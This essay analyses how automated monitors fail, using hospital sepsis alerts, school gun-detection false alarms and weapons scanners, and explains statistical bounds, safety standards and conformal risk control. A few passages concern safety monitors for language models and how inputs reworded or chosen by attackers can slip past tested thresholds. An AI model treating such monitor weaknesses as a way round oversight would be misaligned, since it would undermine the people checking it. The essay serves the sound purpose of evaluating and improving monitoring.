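| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 1% |

Voting makes the monitor more likely to catch threats that it usually catches and less likely to catch those it usually misses. If half of all threats have a 70% chance of detection and half have a 30% chance, voting lowers the flip rate from 42% to 27%, which makes the monitor look more dependable, but sensitivity stays at 50%. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 runs on the asthma case, so a vote among five runs would reduce its chance of a correct answer from 16% to about 3%.

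If an alarm from any one of the five runs were enough, the chance of catching that asthma case would increase to 58%. But a harmless case with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each run would then have a 4.9% chance overall, so the effect is much like lowering the threshold.

Even the majority answer can change from one batch of runs to the next. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared two batches of answers from GPT-4.1-mini to the same exam questions. The most common answer differed between batches for 40% of questions in a science test and 82% in a mathematics competition. The batches were not exact repeats, and the mathematics questions allow many different wrong answers, so a monitor that only chooses between "harmless" and "dangerous" should be more consistent, although its majority vote can still change between batches when a case is close to the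 threshold.

Combining different models can remove errors that repeated runs of one model share, and Fasching and Lelkes recommend it for detecting hate speech. This approach works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If five models all learned to predict the cost of care, like the software Obermeyer and colleagues studied, they would underrate the health needs of many of the same Black patients, and averaging their scores would not correct the error.

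## How people change the error rates of an alarm system

Combining a model with a person, like combining several models, helps only if they make different mistakes. Patients and students are affected by the combined error rates of the monitor and the people who respond to it, which can be much lower or much higher than the monitor's own.

### A second look at every alarm

The monitor in the first section's worked example looks at 100,000 cases, catches 90 of the 100 threats and raises 999 false alarms. Suppose reviewers now check each alarm before anyone acts on it, and confirm 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. If their errors are independent of the monitor's, the results are:

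| | Monitor alone | Monitor and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 90 | 85.5 |
| Misses | 10 | 14.5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.02% |
| PPV | 8% | 81% |

After the monitor's alarm, the odds that the threat is real are 1 to 11. The reviewers' confirmation multiplies those odds by 95/2, or 47.5, raising them to a little over 4 to 1.

Reviewers see only the alarms, so they can't recover the ten threats that set off none. They can only reject alarms, so adding them can lower sensitivity but never raise it. If a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, as in the first section, the weighted total of errors still falls from 1,989 units to about 1,455. That is a reduction of 534 units over 1,089 reviews, so the reviewers are worth having if checking an alarm is less than about half as burdensome as responding fully to a false one. Glancing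 at a picture probably meets that condition, but examining a patient might not.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

The reviewers' 95% and 2% rates can change. One cause is alarm fatigue, the tendency of people to respond less as false alarms accumulate. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered far fewer alarms when most were false. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

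Matching is a poor strategy when misses can do serious harm. If staff answered 8% of alarms to match a PPV of 8%, and chose them at random, they would respond to only about 7 of the 90 threats the monitor had caught. Nurses don't choose at random, and they have more at stake than students in a laboratory. The experiment also can't show how people change over months on a ward. Tuttle and colleagues expect that the 24 false alerts for each true one at Tufts would be unsustainable and might cause fatigue, but they couldn't test this because their monitor didn't show its alerts to clinicians.

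Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They gave the radiologists a suggested rating for each one and told them it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

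| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The task was harder than deciding whether somebody is holding a gun, so the numbers don't apply directly to gun detection. Still, if automation bias led the reviewers in the worked example to confirm half of the false alarms instead of 2%, the system would raise 500 false alarms and its PPV would be 15%.

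Fatigue makes people reject too many alarms and automation bias makes them accept too many, but the two don't cancel out. A guard at a school weapons scanner may wave students through after a red light because the scanner has usually detected a laptop, and also never search a student who gets a green light.

### The clarinet in Florida

Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the reviewers are as good on the monitor's mistakes as on any other harmless case. The correct formula is

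system false-alarm rate = monitor's false-alarm rate × share of its false alarms that reviewers confirm

A company might measure the second figure on random pictures of students and get 2%. In use, though, its reviewers see only the pictures that the software flagged as possible guns, and many of those will look like a gun to a person too.

A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into a code red lockdown because a student was carrying a clarinet. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school's cameras run software from ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company whose analysts review the footage to confirm each alert before the company notifies the school or the police. If ZeroEyes followed that procedure, the software and a trained person both mistook the clarinet for a firearm. Jacobs also infers this, writing that the human layer "apparently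 failed". The principal asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, a pose that would mislead anyone who saw only the footage.

Suppose that one in five of the monitor's 999 false alarms shows something that also looks like a gun to people, and that reviewers confirm half of those and 2% of the rest. They would then pass on about 116 false alarms instead of 20, and the PPV would be 42% instead of 81%. A second reviewer looking at the same picture would help less than the first did. Different information, such as a few more seconds of video or a call to a teacher in the corridor, would probably help more.

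The district pays $250,000 for the service. It has not published how many alerts were real, so outsiders can't tell whether the clarinet alert was a rare mistake.

### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, human reviewers correctly rejected a false alarm, but armed police still came. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The school's cameras run Omnilert, the gun-detection software also used at Antioch High School.

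The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | Software flags Allen | False alarm | Established |
| 7:04 | Omnilert's staff approve the alert and send it on | Reviewers confirm a false alarm | The company's own account |
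| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant cancel it | None | Established |
| By 7:17 | The principal looks at the alert but not the cancellation | A correct decision goes unnoticed | Inspector general's finding |
| 7:17 | She reports it to the school's police officer, who calls the precinct | A cancelled alert gets a new life outside the system | Established |
| 7:21 | Police send officers to the school | Dispatch goes ahead despite the cancellation | Time alleged |
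| 7:23 | Police arrive, and officers draw their guns | Officers had a photo of Allen with the crisps but did not check it | Failure to check the photo alleged |

The officers handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no gun. The lawsuit alleges that they also handcuffed and searched his three friends. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* describes only one student being searched and says the cancellation came after the search, but the district and Omnilert both say it came within about two minutes of the alert.

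The first two errors resemble the clarinet case. Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell told The Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*) that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert hasn't published the image. The school's reviewers received a short video as well as the image, which may be why they got it right when Omnilert's staff had not.

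The next failure was mostly one of communication. The Banner quotes a November 2025 report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which found that the principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the text announcing the cancellation. Smith told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports a claim by the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, that she overrode the cancellation. On Engel's account, better judgement would have prevented the call to the police, but the inspector general's findings suggest that a more prominent cancellation message might have been enough.

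Some doubt about the object may also have been lost before the report reached the first officer. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying an article by Ars Technica, reports that Smith wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The district's procedure puts the reviewers between the software and the police, as in the two-stage calculation. But the alert also went directly to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, and any of them could start a response. Suppose each had a 0.1% chance of acting on a cancelled alert, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would act is 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 1.5%, so police would respond to about 15 of every 1,000 cancelled alerts. The inspector general recommended reviewing the number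 of recipients, moving from text messages to Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and training staff and police twice a year. The district said it had given in-person training before switching the software on, but investigators couldn't verify this because the district produced no attendance logs.

Telling more people about an alert could prevent a missed threat. If the reviewers wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun, a principal who had seen the picture might be the only person to catch the mistake. A compromise is to let the principal challenge a cancellation, but only by calling the safety office. The district now tells administrators to do this, which works only if someone in the office answers.

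CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that both Omnilert and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the system had worked as intended. That fairly describes the software, which is meant to send doubtful images to people, and the three officials who cancelled the alert. It is hard to accept as a description of the whole system, because officers ended up pointing guns at a boy who had a snack.

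The inspector general also found that fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts in the county had required staff to alert the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives. These figures aren't quite equivalent, since an alert about a police officer's own gun would be correct but need no response, but the PPV is evidently very low. Engel puts the number of false positives at 12 a day. Across the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that would be about one per camera every two years, so the low PPV is probably mostly due to how rare guns are.

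The complaint also alleges that the software gave the alert 90% confidence, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. If most alerts have scores close to that, the figure can't be a calibrated probability that the object is a gun. A principal who read it as a 90% chance of a gun would have had good reason to call the police.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and doesn't consider race. That answers the charge that the software uses race as an input, but showing that false alarms are equally common for Black and white students would take a count of false alarms by group. Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which examining the software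 can't settle.

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence, and want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. They also cite text messages in which the principal and the school's police officer joked about the crisps afterwards. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through and told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the students' claims.

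Len Kamdang, another of their lawyers, told Kelleher in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that the case is about people who "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". That describes automation bias well, and it may fit the officers if they had the photo and ignored it. It doesn't fit the three officials who overruled the software in two minutes. Their judgement was sound, but it didn't reach the armed officers.

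### When muting alerts causes misses

Hospitals often try to prevent alarm fatigue by muting repeat alerts. After a patient triggers an alert, the software sends no more alerts about that patient for a fixed period. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the scores from their silent trial at Tufts. The AUC calculated per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.

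Their explanation is that patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off early false alerts, which then suppress the alerts closer to onset. The timing at Tufts made this worse. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later, and 72% of the sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours. If a patient set off an alert one hour after arriving, further alerts for that patient would be muted until the ninth hour, through much of the period when sepsis was most likely to begin.

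Suppose a patient's fast pulse triggers an alert at 1 p.m., and the nurse finds nothing wrong and dismisses it. At 5 p.m. the patient's blood pressure drops and the score crosses the threshold again, but alerts are muted until 9 p.m. Sepsis begins at 7 p.m. The record shows that the monitor raised an alert within eight hours of onset, but the nurse had already dismissed that alert, and muting blocked the second one.

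The example also shows why the fall to 0.53 may overstate the harm. The silence and the study's prediction window both last eight hours, so nearly every patient who develops sepsis during a silence has had an alert inside the window. Muting mainly removes the later alerts, which does little harm if the nurse takes the first one seriously and keeps watching the patient.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* favours silencing. The researchers simulated the same eight-hour rule in their four health systems, and the number of alerts fell substantially. They calculated that without silencing, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. They acknowledge that silencing "cannot improve alert accuracy", and the PPV stayed low in their simulation. To sort true alerts from false ones, they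 suggest team huddles or a quick screen by a bedside nurse, which would serve much the same purpose as the reviewers in the two-stage calculation.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The four-system study measured how many alerts silencing removes, and the Tufts study measured how well the remaining alerts predict sepsis. Hospitals mute alerts so that nurses will respond better to the rest, but neither study observed whether they do. If nurses act on half of all alerts and muting hides a fifth of the useful ones, nurses would have to act on more than 62.5% of the remaining useful alerts (0.5/0.8) for the hospital to catch more sepsis than before. A hospital could lower this required response rate by letting a muted alert sound again when the score climbs well above the level the nurse dismissed, though this would add some false alarms.

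## What can be guaranteed about failure rates before use

A hospital can find out how its nurses respond to muted alerts only by switching the monitor on. Before it does, it would want to know how often the software could fail at worst. Most of the error rates in the previous sections don't show this, because they are estimates, or best guesses from a sample. A bound is a limit that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the same sample.

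Suppose a scanner detects nine of ten test knives. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but a scanner that misses 39% of knives would do at least that well one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 39%. If the scanner detects 900 of 1,000 knives, the estimate is still 10%, but the bound falls to just under 12%.

### Catches in a row

The simplest bound comes from a test in which the monitor catches everything. If its true miss rate is m and the test threats are independent of each other, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the miss rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

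(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so

m ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n threats in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Catches in a row needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
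| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A test can allow one miss, but it has to be longer. For a 1% limit, it needs 473 threats instead of 299. The tester has to decide in advance how many misses to allow. A company that keeps adjusting its scanner and repeating the test until it gets a clean run will eventually pass by luck.

Real tests are often far too small to put a useful bound on the failure rate. In the stadium test in Columbus, the Evolv scanner had 24 chances to detect a large knife. Even if it had detected the knife every time, the test would have shown only that its miss rate was below 12%.

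A bound on the miss rate also depends on the test cases being independent, which is easy to overlook. ChatGPT Health missed none of the textbook emergencies in 128 responses, but these were all to variants of four emergencies. If the responses counted as 128 independent cases, the miss rate would be below 2.3%. If the variants made no difference to the advice, the test contained only four cases, and catching all four rules out only miss rates above 53%.

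The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass, not the share of passing monitors that are good enough. That share depends on how many of the monitors tested were good, just as the share of alarms that are real depends on how common threats are. Suppose a school board gives the 299-threat test to 100 scanners, 90 of which miss 1% of weapons and 10 of which miss 0.1%. On average, 4.5 of the worse scanners and 7.4 of the better ones would pass, so nearly four in ten of the passing scanners would miss 1% of weapons.

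The same arithmetic works for false alarms, and the data for them are easy to collect. A school with 1,000 students has 3,000 entries in three mornings, although these are hardly independent cases, since the same students bring the same bags. Threats are much harder to collect. In the first section's worked example, one case in 1,000 was a threat, so a tester would need about 299,000 real cases to get 299 threats, and would have to recognise each threat.

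### What a clean audit leaves possible

The rule also limits what an operator can learn from auditing a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a monitor has raised no alarm on a million cases, and auditors check 3,000 of them and find no threats. Up to 0.1% of the unflagged cases, or 1,000, could still be missed threats.

If the monitor caught 900 threats over the same period, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% (900/1,900) to 100%. A clean audit of 3,000 cases is therefore consistent with both a perfect monitor and one that misses more than half of all threats.

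| Misses to rule out, among a million unflagged cases | Cases to check, all clean |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 3,000 |
| 100 or more | about 29,500 |
| 10 or more | about 259,000 |
| Even one | 950,000 |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every threat they look at. If they recognise only half, there could be as many as 2,000 misses even when they find no threats in a sample of 3,000.

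### The failure rates that IEC 61508 allows

Engineers who build safety systems for industrial plants already work with limits on failure rates. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out a safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. Some of these functions run all the time, while others act only on demand, when a dangerous situation arises. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum probability of failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) compares these limits with the failure-free record needed to show that software meets them.

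| Level | Failures allowed per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures allowed per hour, if continuous | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The clean records in the table are for 95% confidence. For a monitor, a demand is a threat and a failure is a miss. Few of the monitors in the earlier sections would reach even level 1. The second Epic sepsis model missed 40% of septic patients at the thresholds in the four-system study, and the Evolv scanner missed 42% of large knives in Columbus. Some of Google's probes would reach level 1 on short prompts, with miss rates of 8% to 9%. The comparison is a little unfair to the sepsis model, because its alerts add to the attention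 that doctors and nurses already give their patients, while a relief valve often has no such backup.

The standard recommends development methods but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the failure rate for its level. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which engineers have demonstrated the rate adequately. In a typical attempt they describe, a client wants to use an operating system at level 3 because it has run for 100 million hours without a failure, more than three times the number in the table. But those hours count only if somebody would have noticed every failure and if future inputs have the same distribution as past ones.

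Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same" means identical. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating records won't contain this combination. If it occasionally turns up in a new plant, the software will occasionally fail there, even though all the other inputs are as before. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

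A monitor is probably more vulnerable to this problem than a valve controller, because its inputs seldom keep the same distribution for long.

### What standards and the law ask of AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, before most of today's machine learning. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. In the meantime, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published a companion report on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Its introduction, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), says it is difficult to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do and "to guarantee their performance".

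TR 5469 sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. Where engineers can't show directly that an AI system complies with existing standards, the report suggests separate acceptance criteria for gathering data, learning from it and producing output. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Any bound on the failure rate from those tests then no longer applies.

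Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) say in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* that older safety assessments based on design documents or code are ill-suited to components that learn from data.

TR 5469 is guidance that nobody has to follow, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements, but its development has been slow. ISO/IEC registered the part on requirements as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the part with examples closed in April 2026.

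According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a draft of the next edition, IEC 61508 will apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. The draft has no such provision for class III software, though it says that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs it. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a high safety integrity level for the processor in a weapons detector even though no level applied to the model that identifies weapons.

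Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is broader and much less exact. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. They must state the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. They must also protect the system against attacks such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

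The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't require a confidence bound. It also doesn't specify which measure to use, so a provider can quote a flattering one. A buyer would learn more from the number of test threats and the number of misses, since anyone can calculate a bound from those.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Enough testing can establish the bounds described so far. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testers cannot feasibly verify the much lower failure rates that aircraft need. Life-critical software was usually required to have a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

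By the rule above, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut this to 34 years, and a single failure would lengthen the test.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such tests by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after the 23rd fix, but finding that last bug would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

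The other hope was redundancy, in which several teams each write a version of the program and the system takes the majority output, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three versions each failed on one input in a million, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

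At very low failure rates, testing can't confirm that versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Anyone who combines monitors can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If two monitors each miss 1% of threats, together they miss 0.01% if their errors are independent and 1% if they miss the same threats. Showing the lower rate directly, with 95% confidence, would require testing the pair on 29,956 threats without a miss.

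Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about one half. If a monitor has caught n threats in a row, and every miss rate was equally likely at the outset, the chance that it will catch the next n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After 299 catches, the chance of catching the next 299 is 300/599, or 50.1%.

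Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 16 days. Monitors for language models seem to have a similar advantage, since a developer can run stored prompts through them far faster than users would send new ones. But somebody has to know which prompts are harmful, and a million rewordings of 400 attacks amount to much closer to 400 separate tests than to a million.

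These limits hardly matter for most of the monitors described so far, because a test of ordinary size easily reveals a miss rate of 40%. But they do matter for stronger claims. No finite number of tests could have proved that Evolv's scanner would detect all weapons. An AI developer that could tolerate missing only one in a million attempts to get help with a biological weapon would need about three million independent examples of such attempts to show that its monitor was good enough.

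### Adding evidence from outside the test

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Others use Bayesian methods, which combine test results with a prior, an estimate of how likely each failure rate was before the test.

Some of the work that Ladkin and Littlewood cite combines a record of operation without failure with evidence that the software has no faults. Suppose engineers have written a short program, checked it by mathematical proof and are 90% sure that it has no faults. It then handles 3,000 demands without failing. However often a fault would make it fail, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 76,000. If the engineers had instead started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance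 would be about 1 in 3,000.

That improvement comes entirely from the 90% confidence. Such confidence can be reasonable for a valve controller with a clear specification. It makes no sense for a sepsis model or a weapons scanner, because everyone involved already knows that the monitor will miss some threats.

The prior for a monitor would have to come from other tests, for example of an earlier version. The developer can express it as a number of catches treated as already made. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the developer needs 2,995 catches in all. If the real test contains 299 threats, the prior has to supply the other 2,696, so nine-tenths of the evidence comes from outside the test. This might be fair if the previous version caught that many similar threats and little has changed since. But a new version can miss cases that the old one caught, so a buyer should ask for the evidence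 behind the 2,696 catches.

Many Bayesian calculations assume a single failure probability for all cases. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, call this "rarely adequate" for machine learning because performance depends so much on context. For example, a camera system that works well on a clear day may fail in heavy rain.

The method divides the operating conditions into situations, estimates the failure rate separately for each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. It can also update them with data collected in use. Three conditions with two values each, such as rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, give eight situations. To show a miss rate below 1% in each, a tester would need 299 catches per situation, or 2,392 in total. This is a lot of testing, but it is needed because 299 catches on dry, calm days are not good evidence about the miss rate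 on wet nights.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Up to this point the threshold has been fixed and the tester has tried to bound the miss rate. A developer can also start from an acceptable miss rate and work out the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general rule for this that works with any model. For a monitor's misses, it has four steps:

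1. Collect n known threats that the developer did not use in training, and let the monitor score them.
2. Choose a target miss rate, such as 5%.
3. For each possible threshold, count how many of the n threats score below it. These are the misses.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target.

With 199 threats and a 5% target, misses + 1 can be at most 10, so the rule allows nine misses. If no two threats have the same score, the developer sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and the nine threats below it are the misses.

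This works because the next real threat, if it comes from the same source as the 199, is equally likely to have any rank among all 200 scores. The monitor will miss it only if it scores below the threshold, which puts it among the ten lowest. The chance of that is 10/200, or exactly 5%. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next threat is a miss. With fewer than 19 threats, this counting method can't produce a threshold that meets a 5% target, so the developer has to flag everything.

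This argument requires no assumption about the model. Even a monitor that scored cases at random would meet the target by raising an alarm on about 95% of all cases, including harmless ones. The guarantee is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, which the developer has to measure separately.

The 5% is also an average over both the next threat and the 199 threats the developer happened to collect. For a particular set of 199, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold will usually be between about 2.5% and 8%, and it will be above 5% in 46% of such sets. A hospital that wants 95% confidence that its own monitor misses no more than 5% of threats should choose a threshold that misses only four of the 199 threats instead of nine, and accept the extra false alarms.

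Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of growths in the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of each growth's area on average. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images to set the threshold and another 781 to check the result. The average share missed was 9.87%, which met the target. The standard deviation between splits was 1.14 percentage points, so the share missed was above 10% in many individual splits.

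The average also doesn't protect every group, because most of the misses may fall in one of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest calculating a threshold for each group and using the most cautious one for everybody. At Tufts, a 5% target would allow one miss among the 54 septic patients under 34. Meeting that limit would probably require a much lower threshold, and the false-alarm rate for patients over 69 was already 32%.

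The guarantee also covers only threats like those somebody found, so it leaves out cases of sepsis that doctors and the monitor both miss.

The rule requires an error measure that never gets worse when the threshold is lowered. Misses meet this requirement because lowering the threshold can't turn a catch into a miss. PPV can rise or fall, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail by almost any amount for such measures. More recent work relaxes this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a wider range of algorithms and applies them to predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that developers can still control the error if they choose from a limited list of thresholds and have enough test cases for the length of the list.

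### When future threats are different

The ranking argument fails if the next threat comes from a different source than the threats used to set the threshold. For example, a threshold that catches 95% of septic patients at Emory has no guaranteed detection rate at Michigan.

How far the guarantee can fail depends on the total variation distance between the old threats and the new ones. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. "The monitor misses the threat" is one such event, so if the new threat is independent of the test cases,

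new miss rate ≤ target + total variation distance

Suppose 80% of next year's threats resemble this year's and 20% are of a kind that has never occurred before. The distance is 20%, and a 5% guarantee becomes a guarantee of 25%. In the worst case, the monitor misses all the new threats and 5% of the old kind, for a total of 24%, so the bound is nearly exact here. (The bound that Angelopoulos and colleagues print is far looser. It adds up a separate distance for every test case, so with 199 cases a distance of one percentage point already pushes it past 100%.)

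Developers rarely know this distance before use. Once they have measured the miss rate on new threats, the inequality gives a minimum for it. For example, the Android malware detector whose miss rate rose from 1.7% to 50.5% must have faced threats at a distance of at least about 49 percentage points from the earlier ones. Measuring the distance in advance would require a sample of future threats, and a developer who had one could simply use it to reset the threshold.

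Weighting the test set can correct for some changes in the mix of cases. If a hospital expects more elderly patients next year, it can give those in its test set more weight when it applies the rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when the weights are correct and the same readings still imply the same danger. The weights can come from unlabelled cases, since they depend only on how common each kind of patient is. Weighting can't help with a kind of threat that is missing from the test set, because there are no examples to weight.

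### What formal verification can prove

Attackers choose their inputs to get past the monitor, so their threats won't resemble a random sample of past ones. Formal verification gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling, by proving mathematically that no change within a stated range can alter the monitor's verdict on a particular case.

Suppose a scanner calculates a score of 2 × size − shine and raises an alarm at 10 or above. A knife has a size reading of 8 and a shine reading of 3, so it scores 13. If each reading can change by up to 0.5 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 2 × 7.5 − 3.5 = 11.5. This shows that the alarm will go off for all of the infinitely many combinations of readings in that range, without testing each one.

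A verifier for a neural network can carry ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, because the calculation treats related quantities as if they could vary independently. The verifier may then fail to prove that a verdict is stable even when it is. More exact methods become very slow on large networks.

A proof of this kind does not show whether the original verdict was right. If the scanner misses a knife, a verifier may prove that it will still miss the knife after any small change. The range of changes also has to be small and easy to describe in numbers, such as a slight change in the brightness of each pixel. A student who puts a knife inside a laptop changes the reading far more than that, and nobody has a formula for all the ways to hide a knife.

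The proof also applies only to the cases the developer starts from. If a verifier succeeds for 299 independently chosen knives, the developer knows that no small change will hide any of those 299. For other knives, the developer must again rely on the rule of three, and can say with 95% confidence that small changes could hide fewer than 1% of knives like those tested.

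## How a failing monitor can be noticed while it runs

The bounds in the previous section hold only while new threats resemble the tested ones, and new threats will eventually differ from those. Operators therefore need a way to notice when a monitor's error rates get worse. They can watch the incoming cases, the number of alarms, or the confirmed errors. Here, an alarm is still the monitor's verdict that a case is dangerous, while a warning is a sign that the monitor itself is failing.

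### Inputs, alarm counts and confirmed errors

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Within hours or days | Rising errors while the readings as a whole look the same |
| Changed number of alarms | Within days | Rising misses where threats are rare, and changes that cancel out |
| Confirmed errors | After weeks or years | Misses that never come to light, and failures in small groups |

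Confirmed errors are the only direct evidence of the three, but confirming them requires knowing the true answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that these answers are often unavailable while a system runs, so operators use changes in its inputs and outputs as a substitute for measuring its accuracy.

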